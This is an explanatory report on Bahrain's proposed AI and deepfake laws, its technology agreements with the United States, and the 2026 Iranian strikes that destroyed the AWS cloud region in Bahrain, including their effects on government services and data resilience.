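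A more serious weakness was that the bill would apply only to entities based in Bahrain, whereas the data law also covers organisations abroad that use infrastructure in the country. Many of the best-known chatbots and image generators come from foreign companies. A Bahraini start-up would need a licence to develop a chatbot, while a foreign competitor with no office in Bahrain could offer one to the same customers without a licence. However, this objection is hard to reconcile with the first one. If some foreign AI services also escape the data law because they use no equipment in Bahrain, existing law leaves a gap.

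Last, the government objected to the Cabinet's role, wanting it to set broad directions and leave the details of an AI strategy to specialised bodies. The work has gone this way in practice, with iGA organising the consultations on the draft national strategy. The bill already told ministries to write rules for their own sectors, so the disagreement seems to have been about how much detail the Cabinet should approve.

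The government also asked for technical studies of AI's risks and benefits, and proposed a regulatory sandbox instead of strict rules. It pointed out that most countries still relied on general policies. A sandbox, like the one the central bank runs for financial firms, could help regulators learn how a new medical or transport system behaves before they write rules for it. It would not prevent people from using AI to commit fraud, because they would not submit their systems for supervised testing.

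No direct reply from the sponsors is on record. As the proposal went to the government, Al Shehabi had told the newspaper Al Ayam in an interview that countries with comprehensive AI laws would be the first to attract AI companies and talent, because the laws would protect developers and investors as well as users. The Daily Tribune's account of the interview contains no evidence for this claim. Clear rules can reassure investors, but a licence requirement may also lead small developers to set up in a country without one.

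### A second text, with ten-year jail terms

Reports of ten-year jail terms for misusing AI come from a different proposal, by Mohammed Al Ahmed, a member of the Council of Representatives. The Daily Tribune's *10-year jail term for ‘misusing’ AI* reported that the chamber's legal committee was about to discuss it. Al Ahmed argued that Bahrain urgently needed rules because it had no law covering AI, which implies that the Shura Council's text had not become law.

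His proposal had five sections and would create a National Centre for Artificial Intelligence under the Ministry of Interior. Every AI system would need the regulators' approval before use. Humans would have to oversee any AI decisions affecting people's rights, particularly in law, health and finance. Breaches of the rules on data protection and transparency would carry fines of BD1,000 to BD5,000. Developers and users of tools that spread falsehoods, tamper with data or help online crime could face up to five years in prison, while the ten-year maximum was for the most serious crimes.

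This proposal raises more serious concerns about free expression than the Shura Council's. Someone who spread a falsehood by honest mistake could face a five-year sentence, unless the offence required the person to know that the statement was false. The centre that would license AI tools and enforce the rules would be under the authority of the ministry in charge of the police. The centre could also amend legal standards as technology changed, so the rules might change without a vote in parliament.

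No committee decision on Al Ahmed's text has come to light, and it remained a proposal with no legal force.

### The deepfake proposal

In November 2025 Al Shehabi, Fakhro, Hassan and Al Zayed, now joined by fellow Shura Council member Khalid Al Maskati, proposed a narrower measure. It would add an offence for deepfakes to the 2014 cybercrime law, as Article 10 bis. Deepfakes are images, video or sound that AI has made or altered so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not.

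The offence would apply to anyone who produces or falsifies audio or visual material, intending to circulate it, where the material exposes another person to contempt or punishment, offends their honour, damages a family's reputation or serves an unlawful purpose. The Daily Tribune's *Deepfake creators face jail, hefty fines* reports a penalty of imprisonment, a fine of BD3,000 to BD10,000 (about 8,000 to 26,500 dollars), or both. The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain Moves to Criminalize AI Misuse in Deepfake and Defamation Cases* reports that the sponsors, in their reasoning, accept that AI tools are also useful in engineering, art and education.

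Al Zayed's legal committee found the proposal constitutional. The foreign affairs, defence and national security committee, which led the review, doubted that the proposal was needed or workable, The Daily Tribune's *Jail and BD10,000 fine in deepfake proposal* reported before the debate. The committee's chairman, Ali Al Rumaihi, told Gulf Daily News that Articles 290, 364 and 370 of the Penal Code and Article 23 of the cybercrime law already covered defamation, false attribution, invasion of privacy and the publication of fabricated content. He thought the law should punish an act for its consequences, whatever tool the offender used.

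The Ministry of Justice agreed. The Ministry of Interior said it had recorded no standalone deepfake cases and that detection methods were not reliable enough to prove a crime, especially with complex videos. According to The Daily Tribune's *Deepfake Offence Proposal Returned for Further Study*, the ministry also objected to the extra staff and forensic checks a new offence would require.

The sponsors replied in the chamber in February 2026. Fakhro said the existing articles dealt with privacy violations involving real acts, while deepfakes show events that never happened. Al Shehabi saw no sense in waiting for the first victim, and cited a case in the United Arab Emirates in which he said thieves had used voice-changing technology to steal $35 million. Al Zayed wanted the offence to cover people who knowingly share such material. Gulf Daily News' *Intense debate over proposal on misuse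 of deepfake technology* reports that 32 of the 35 members present voted to send the proposal back to the committee, which had recommended rejecting it. Ibtisam Al Dallal voted against, and two members did not vote.

If a parent made a fake video of a head teacher taking a bribe and posted it in a school chat group, prosecutors could charge the parent with defamation under existing law, because the video makes a false and damaging accusation. Under the deepfake proposal, the parent would face either imprisonment or a fine of at least BD3,000. The new offence would not cover other parents who forwarded the video unless the committee adopted Al Zayed's suggestion.

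Under the 2024 AI proposal, the parent would face a fine of at most BD2,000 if prosecutors treated the video as a violation of privacy. If they treated it as deception, the parent could face up to three years in jail and a fine of BD5,000 to BD20,000. The head teacher could also claim compensation.

The ministries' case looks strong for a fake like this one. Fakhro's argument is stronger when a fake humiliates someone without accusing them of anything, because defamation may then be harder to prove. The ministries' point about detection is less convincing, because a court hearing a defamation case would also have to decide whether the video was genuine if the defendant insisted it was.

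The proposed offence could cover political satire, which often aims to bring a public figure into contempt. The reported wording does not require that anyone be deceived, so an obviously comic AI video of a minister could fall within the offence. The reported debate did not address this problem.

The Daily Tribune reported that the Shura Council had separately approved in principle tougher penalties for eavesdropping, secret photography and sharing private messages, and that a speaker in that debate also raised deepfakes. In June 2026 a committee was still considering the deepfake proposal and expected to bring it back in the next session, according to Akhbar Al Khaleej's *«الشورى» يستعرض 8 اقتراحات بقوانين في مجالات «السياحة الصحية» و«الطاقة المتجددة»* (2026).

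### The 2026 bill

One of Al Rumaihi's objections to the deepfake proposal was that such rules would fit better in the comprehensive AI law Bahrain was preparing. In June 2026, Al Zayed told Gulf Daily News that the planned law would draw on the European framework and an Arab model law, a template that Arab states can adapt. She also told an Inter-Parliamentary Union session that work on the legislation was continuing, according to The Daily Tribune's *AI Strengthens Legislative Efficiency, Bahrain Tells IPU*.

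The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, sets strict requirements for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, and places few or no requirements on most others. According to press reports, Bahrain's 2024 AI proposal would require a licence to develop any kind of AI. If Bahrain followed the European approach closely, the developer of a simple photo-sorting program might need no permission, while the developer of a system for ranking job applicants would have to test and document it.

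It is unclear how much the new text differs from the old one. In July, Al Zayed told Al Bilad about a bill with a full chapter of sanctions, including warnings, administrative fines that rise with the gravity of the violation, and withdrawal of licences (*الزايد لـ “البلاد”: سحب الترخيص أبرز عقوبات إساءة استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 2026). The 2024 AI proposal contained the same three sanctions, so the bill may be a revision of that proposal, or even the version that IPU listed as under review in the lower chamber two months earlier.

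On 11 October 2026, the Gulf Daily News article *AI legislation ‘must keep pace with technological changes’* (2026) described the law as still under debate and reported a call from the Shura Council for a flexible framework that would protect people without holding back innovation. No later vote or ratification has come to light.

The parliamentary calendar could affect what happens next. The current legislative term, the sixth, began in December 2022 and lasts four years unless the King extends it. The Daily Tribune's *Shura Council Clears 14 Decree-Laws in Fourth Session* reports that a royal order closed the term's fourth session in 2026. In October, both chambers were preparing for new sessions. An extension would keep members in their seats and their proposals pending.

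The end of the parliamentary term would affect the texts differently. Under parliamentary rules published by the Legislation and Legal Opinion Commission, a proposal lapses when its sponsors lose their membership, unless other members sign it. The deepfake proposal could lapse under this rule because the Shura Council has not approved it. The rules exempt proposals that a chamber has approved and sent to the government, which must still draft them and refer them to the Council of Representatives. The 2024 AI proposal is exempt, so a change of membership alone would not end it. Once a text has become a government bill, its progress in a new term appears to depend on the government asking parliament to take it up again. That would leave the decision on a general AI law to the government, which objected to the 2024 text.

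## Agreements with the United States and war damage to the cloud, 2023 to 2026

While parliament debated an AI law, the government made agreements abroad that could affect whose technology Bahrain buys. The most important are with the United States, which bases its Fifth Fleet in Bahrain. The alliance also carries a risk for Bahrain's cloud services. In 2026 Iran attacked Gulf states that host American forces, and the attacks put the AWS region in Bahrain out of service.

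### The 2023 security and prosperity agreement

On 13 September 2023 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, and Bahrain's crown prince and prime minister, Salman bin Hamad Al Khalifa, signed the Comprehensive Security Integration and Prosperity Agreement (C-SIPA) in Washington. Britain later joined the agreement, which took effect for it on 19 June 2025. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office published the full text in Britain's treaty series as *Comprehensive Security Integration and Prosperity Agreement* (2026).

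Defence is the largest part of the agreement. If an outside power attacks or threatens one party, the parties must meet at once at the most senior levels to decide how to respond, but they have no duty to fight. AGSIW's *Bahrain Sets the Pace for Enhanced Gulf Security Cooperation*, an analysis from a Washington institute on the Gulf states, notes that the text stops short of a NATO-style guarantee.

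In Article IV, on technology, the parties agree to cooperate in science, share standards for securing their networks, software and hardware, and promote a more secure and diverse supply chain for digital equipment, especially in telecommunications. The article refers to "trusted technologies" but does not define them. AFP, in a report on SpaceWar, took the phrase as an allusion to avoiding suppliers, often Chinese, that Washington considers unsafe. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) referred to "trusted vendors", which does not appear in the agreement. The agreement also does not mention China, AI, chips or cloud computing.

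Bahrain could therefore go on buying Chinese equipment without clearly breaking any term. If the United States objected, the parties would have to settle the matter by consultation, because Article V bars them from taking disputes to any court or tribunal. The same article makes all cooperation subject to available funds and each party's laws.

The White House called the agreement a binding international agreement but not a treaty, according to *The United States and Bahrain Sign Comprehensive Security Integration and Prosperity Agreement* (2024). In American law, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A party may leave with six months' notice once the agreement has been in force for five years.

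The defence article requires military coordination at least twice a year and an annual working group. The group met in Bahrain on 1 November 2025, according to CENTCOM's *Bahrain, UK, U.S. Hold Annual Defence Working Group Meeting* (2025). The technology article sets up no comparable body. Its clearest result so far is a joint initiative on geospatial technology, which uses mapping and location data. The White House's *The United States and Bahrain Launch Geospatial Acceleration Initiative Under C-SIPA* (2024) traces the initiative to the agreement's advanced technology track. No AI project under C-SIPA is publicly known.

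### The $17 billion announcement of July 2025

The Crown Prince returned to Washington in July 2025. Bahraini and American organisations held a signing ceremony on 15 July, and he met President Donald Trump the next day. Reuters' *Bahrain announces $17 billion in US deals during Trump talks* (2025) describes the deals as plans to invest more than $17 billion in the United States. The total includes purchases as well as investments, and much of it is unrelated to technology.

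The most detailed breakdown of the deals comes from Bahrain's state news agency, as reported in Arab News' *Bahrain, US firms sign $17bn in deals to deepen economic ties*. American officials gave a slightly different list to The Washington Times (2025) and The Jerusalem Post.

| Item | Bahraini and American parties | Reported value | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Boeing aircraft and 40 General Electric engines | Gulf Air; Boeing and General Electric | About $7 billion | Purchase that Bahrain was expected to sign |
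| Investment in the United States | Bahraini financial institutions and private firms | $10.7 billion | Pledge |
| Aluminium projects | Mumtalakat, the sovereign wealth fund; several US companies | $2 billion | Signed deals, terms not reported |
| Government computing and telecoms infrastructure | Government; Cisco | None reported | Agreement, according to Bahrain; expected, according to US officials |
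| Oracle products or services, not specified | Bahrain; Oracle | None reported | Expected agreement |
| 800-kilometre subsea cable linking Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq | Not reported | None reported | Plan |

The aircraft and the private investment pledge alone add up to $17.7 billion. The aluminium deals would bring the total close to $20 billion, so they probably overlap with the pledge. That leaves little of the $17 billion for Cisco, Oracle and the cable, so it is not a technology package. None of the reported items is specifically for AI.

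The cable might be important to Bahrain, although no price is given for it. Its several optical fibres would connect the four countries to global networks. An island that sells data storage needs more than one route for its traffic, so that if a ship's anchor cuts one cable, operators can send the data through another.

American officials said Bahrain planned to replace Chinese servers with Cisco products. According to Arab News, Bahrain described the Cisco agreement only as providing digital solutions for government information and telecommunications infrastructure. Neither account gives the number of servers, their owners or a deadline.

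Chinese companies also supply Bahrain's mobile networks. In 2019 the operator VIVA Bahrain, now stc Bahrain, agreed to use Huawei products in its 5G network. A plan to replace servers would not necessarily affect that network, since mobile radio equipment is a different product. To remove Chinese technology altogether, the government would have to deal with private operators as well as its own computer rooms, and probably decide who pays.

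There is no public evidence that Bahrain has since replaced the servers, signed a contract with Oracle or laid the cable. A state can arrange such projects quietly, so the plans have not necessarily failed, but for now they are best treated as announced intentions.

### American rules on AI chips

A company that wanted to train large AI models in Bahrain would also face US export controls on chips. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department extended its licence requirement for the most advanced AI chips to Bahrain and most other Gulf states, because officials were concerned that China could obtain restricted chips through third countries. In May 2025 the department dropped a broader rule that would have limited the computing power available to most of the world, but this did not end the 2023 requirement. No later exemption for Bahrain has come to light.

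C-SIPA does not remove the requirement, because it makes all cooperation subject to domestic law. An American exporter would still have to follow the export rules even if both governments wanted the sale. The July 2025 announcements do not mention an allocation of chips to Bahrain.

Bahrain's neighbours have made much larger deals with the United States. In May 2025 Saudi Arabia committed to invest $600 billion in the United States, according to the White House (2025). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the United Arab Emirates announced over $200 billion in deals, on top of an earlier $1.4 trillion commitment. These totals cover far more than AI, but they include very large computing projects, such as a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

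### The strikes on the AWS region

The war began in late February 2026 with an American and Israeli campaign against Iran, which retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf countries. On 1 March errors began to rise in one of the three AWS availability zones in Bahrain. According to the status notices reproduced on Sentivel's page *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, AWS first reported a "localized power issue" and expected repairs to take many hours. It then extended the estimate to at least a day, and later stopped giving one.

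On 2 March AWS said the cause was drones, which had directly struck two of its facilities in the Emirates and damaged one in Bahrain by coming down nearby, according to *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (Chan, 2026). The strikes damaged buildings and cut power in both countries, and water from firefighting caused further damage in some places. AWS advised customers to copy their data to regions in the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific.

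The region was still partly working three weeks later, when a second disruption began on the night of Monday 23 March. The National (2026) linked it to drone activity. AWS confirmed it the next day but did not give the location or describe the damage.

Another strike was reported on 1 April. Amazon declined to comment on it, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. Other evidence shows the region failed at about this time. On 26 March MongoDB, a database company whose service runs partly on AWS, recorded in its log *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that customers could no longer modify their Bahrain databases. On 1 April it recorded that those databases were not operational and that customers could neither move them nor restore them from backups. AWS dates the loss of a second zone, and with it the whole region, to April.

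Iran claimed more strikes in July. On 21 July its Revolutionary Guards said cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, according to Euronews' *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Amazon and the two governments had not responded when the article appeared, and w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation on the AWS dashboard a day later. The Guards had already declared the site "attacked and destroyed" in April, so their claim alone is weak evidence of new damage. An outage would not confirm new damage either, because the AWS region was already offline.

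### Iran's stated reasons

Iran has given several reasons for attacking the site. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that after the first strike, Iran's Fars News Agency said the country had deliberately targeted the Bahrain facility to identify the role of such centres in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* reports that in April the Guards described their attack as retaliation for assassinations. They cited American attacks on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin as the reason for the strike they claimed on 21 July.

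The general claim about military use has some basis, since Fortune reports that the US military runs some of its work on AWS, including the AI model Claude for some intelligence functions. But AWS has regions around the world, and there is no public evidence that this work runs in Bahrain. Under the laws of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. Iran would have to show that the particular site met both conditions, and the US military's use of AWS elsewhere would not be enough.

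It is also uncertain whether Iran meant to hit the Bahrain facility on 1 March. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, considers it highly likely that Iran deliberately targeted data centres in the Emirates, because its strikes had been so precise. In Bahrain the drone landed near the facility, so it may have narrowly missed or been aimed at something else. The April and July claims leave less doubt about Iran's intentions.

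### Why three zones were not enough

A careful customer runs an application in two or three availability zones at once and keeps copies of its data in each, so users may not notice if a fire closes one of the zones.

The design works best when zones fail independently. If each of three zones had a one per cent chance of burning down in a given year, and the fires were unrelated, the chance of losing all three would be one in a million. In a war the failures are related, because an attacker who can reach one site can usually reach the others and has a reason to try. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes in the Emirates, which took out two of three zones at once, defeated standard multi-zone recovery plans.

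In Bahrain, two zones failed about a month apart. During March, customers could still move from the damaged zone to the two others, and AWS says most moved their work out of the region before the second zone failed. A customer that moved only to another zone in Bahrain had followed the usual advice for a fire, but could still lose everything when the second zone failed in April.

A copy in a distant region protects against this, but it costs more because the customer pays to store the data twice and to move it between the two places. The customer also has to decide how often to copy, because a shop that copies its orders once a night can lose a day's orders. Finally, the customer needs the legal right to hold the second copy abroad, which can be difficult for banks and ministries to get.

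### Effects on government and banks

On 24 March the government's online procedures portal and several other services were inaccessible, according to AFP's *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). The country's main telecoms company apologised to customers for a technical problem. AFP did not establish that AWS caused each failure, though the timing makes a connection likely. In a 2025 blog post quoted by AFP, AWS said that more than 85 per cent of the Bahraini government's workload was in the cloud.

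The cloud-first policy had encouraged this dependence. An earlier warning came in October 2025, when a worldwide cloud outage disrupted a few government systems, websites and applications, as iGA (2025) acknowledged. Those systems could be restored once engineers fixed the fault, but after the strikes any record held only in the Bahrain region was gone. The government has not published a list of the systems it moved in time or of any records it lost, so the lasting harm to public services is unknown.

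Banks reported few problems. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Bahrain's Banking and Financial Sector Continues to Operate Normally* (2026), dated 11 March, before the second disruption, said payment systems were working efficiently and securely. The Daily Tribune's *BBK resumes full branch operations across Bahrain* (2026) reported that the lender BBK reopened its full branch network on 25 March and promised continued access to its app. Both institutions had reason to reassure depositors during a war, but a long failure of the payment system would have been hard to hide.

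Some foreign customers did worse. SadaPay, a Pakistani payments app, kept running on AWS in Bahrain for about three weeks after the first strike, then went offline for all its users in late March. Dawn's *Sadapay says app unavailable after Amazon Web Services disrupted in Bahrain* quotes the company as saying that conditions in the region had worsened overnight.

In response to the attacks, the Emirati central bank temporarily allowed banks to move some data abroad. Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026) reported on 10 March that no other Gulf state had loosened its rules similarly, and Bahrain is not known to have done so since. Many Bahraini companies may not have needed permission, because the Personal Data Protection Law already allows transfers to more than eighty listed countries. Banks would also have to meet the CBB's outsourcing rules.

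### What a data embassy can protect

Bahrain's data embassy law, Decree-Law 56 of 2018, sets out which country's courts and officials have power over a foreign customer's data, but it cannot prevent the data from being destroyed.

Suppose the Cabinet had designated both Italy and the AWS data centres, and an Italian manufacturer kept its only copy of some engineering drawings in those data centres. Before the war, an Italian court could have ordered AWS to disclose the drawings, while a Bahraini court could not. After April 2026, the Italian court would still have had this power, but AWS would have had no drawings to hand over. A second copy in Frankfurt would have let the manufacturer carry on working, but the decree-law would not have covered that copy because it applies only to data centres in Bahrain.

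Even full diplomatic status would not have protected the customer, because an embassy's immunity stops the host state from entering the building, and Bahrain was not the attacker. The decree-law controls who may read the customer's files, but gives the customer no say over who else uses the same data centre, or whether an enemy state regards one of those other users as military.

Estonia keeps copies of state data in Luxembourg, far from the original systems, which protects against a different danger. Bahrain could do the same for its essential records, but it would need an agreement with the host country because the decree-law covers only foreigners' data inside Bahrain. No such agreement is publicly known.

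The strikes also weaken the commercial case for the law. A foreign company can still value Bahrain's legal terms, but it must now also pay for a second copy of its data outside Bahrain. Some companies will find it simpler to store their data elsewhere from the start.

### The region in late 2026

AWS announced on 15 September that it could not restore data stored only in its Bahrain region, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026). The damage spanned several zones and exceeded what the region was designed to withstand. In the Emirates, AWS gave up on data recovery in only one of the three zones. Sentivel still showed a major outage in both regions after AWS posted these updates.

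The two announcements also differ on AWS's plans. AWS said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure in the Emirates and would report on restoring services there in the coming months. For Bahrain, it promised customers long-term support and a further update in early 2027, but did not mention replacing infrastructure. In the spring, it had still spoken of restoring normal operations in Bahrain over several months. The later wording would allow AWS either to rebuild in Bahrain or to serve Bahraini customers from another country.

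Saudi Arabia may be one such country. At the end of August, AWS was on track to open its first region there in December 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026). AWS also plans to provide up to 50 megawatts of AI computing capacity there by 2028 with HUMAIN, a company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. A Saudi region would be close enough to give a Bahraini ministry fast connections. But the ministry's data would fall under Saudi law unless the two governments agreed otherwise, and the data centers would still be within range of Iranian missiles.
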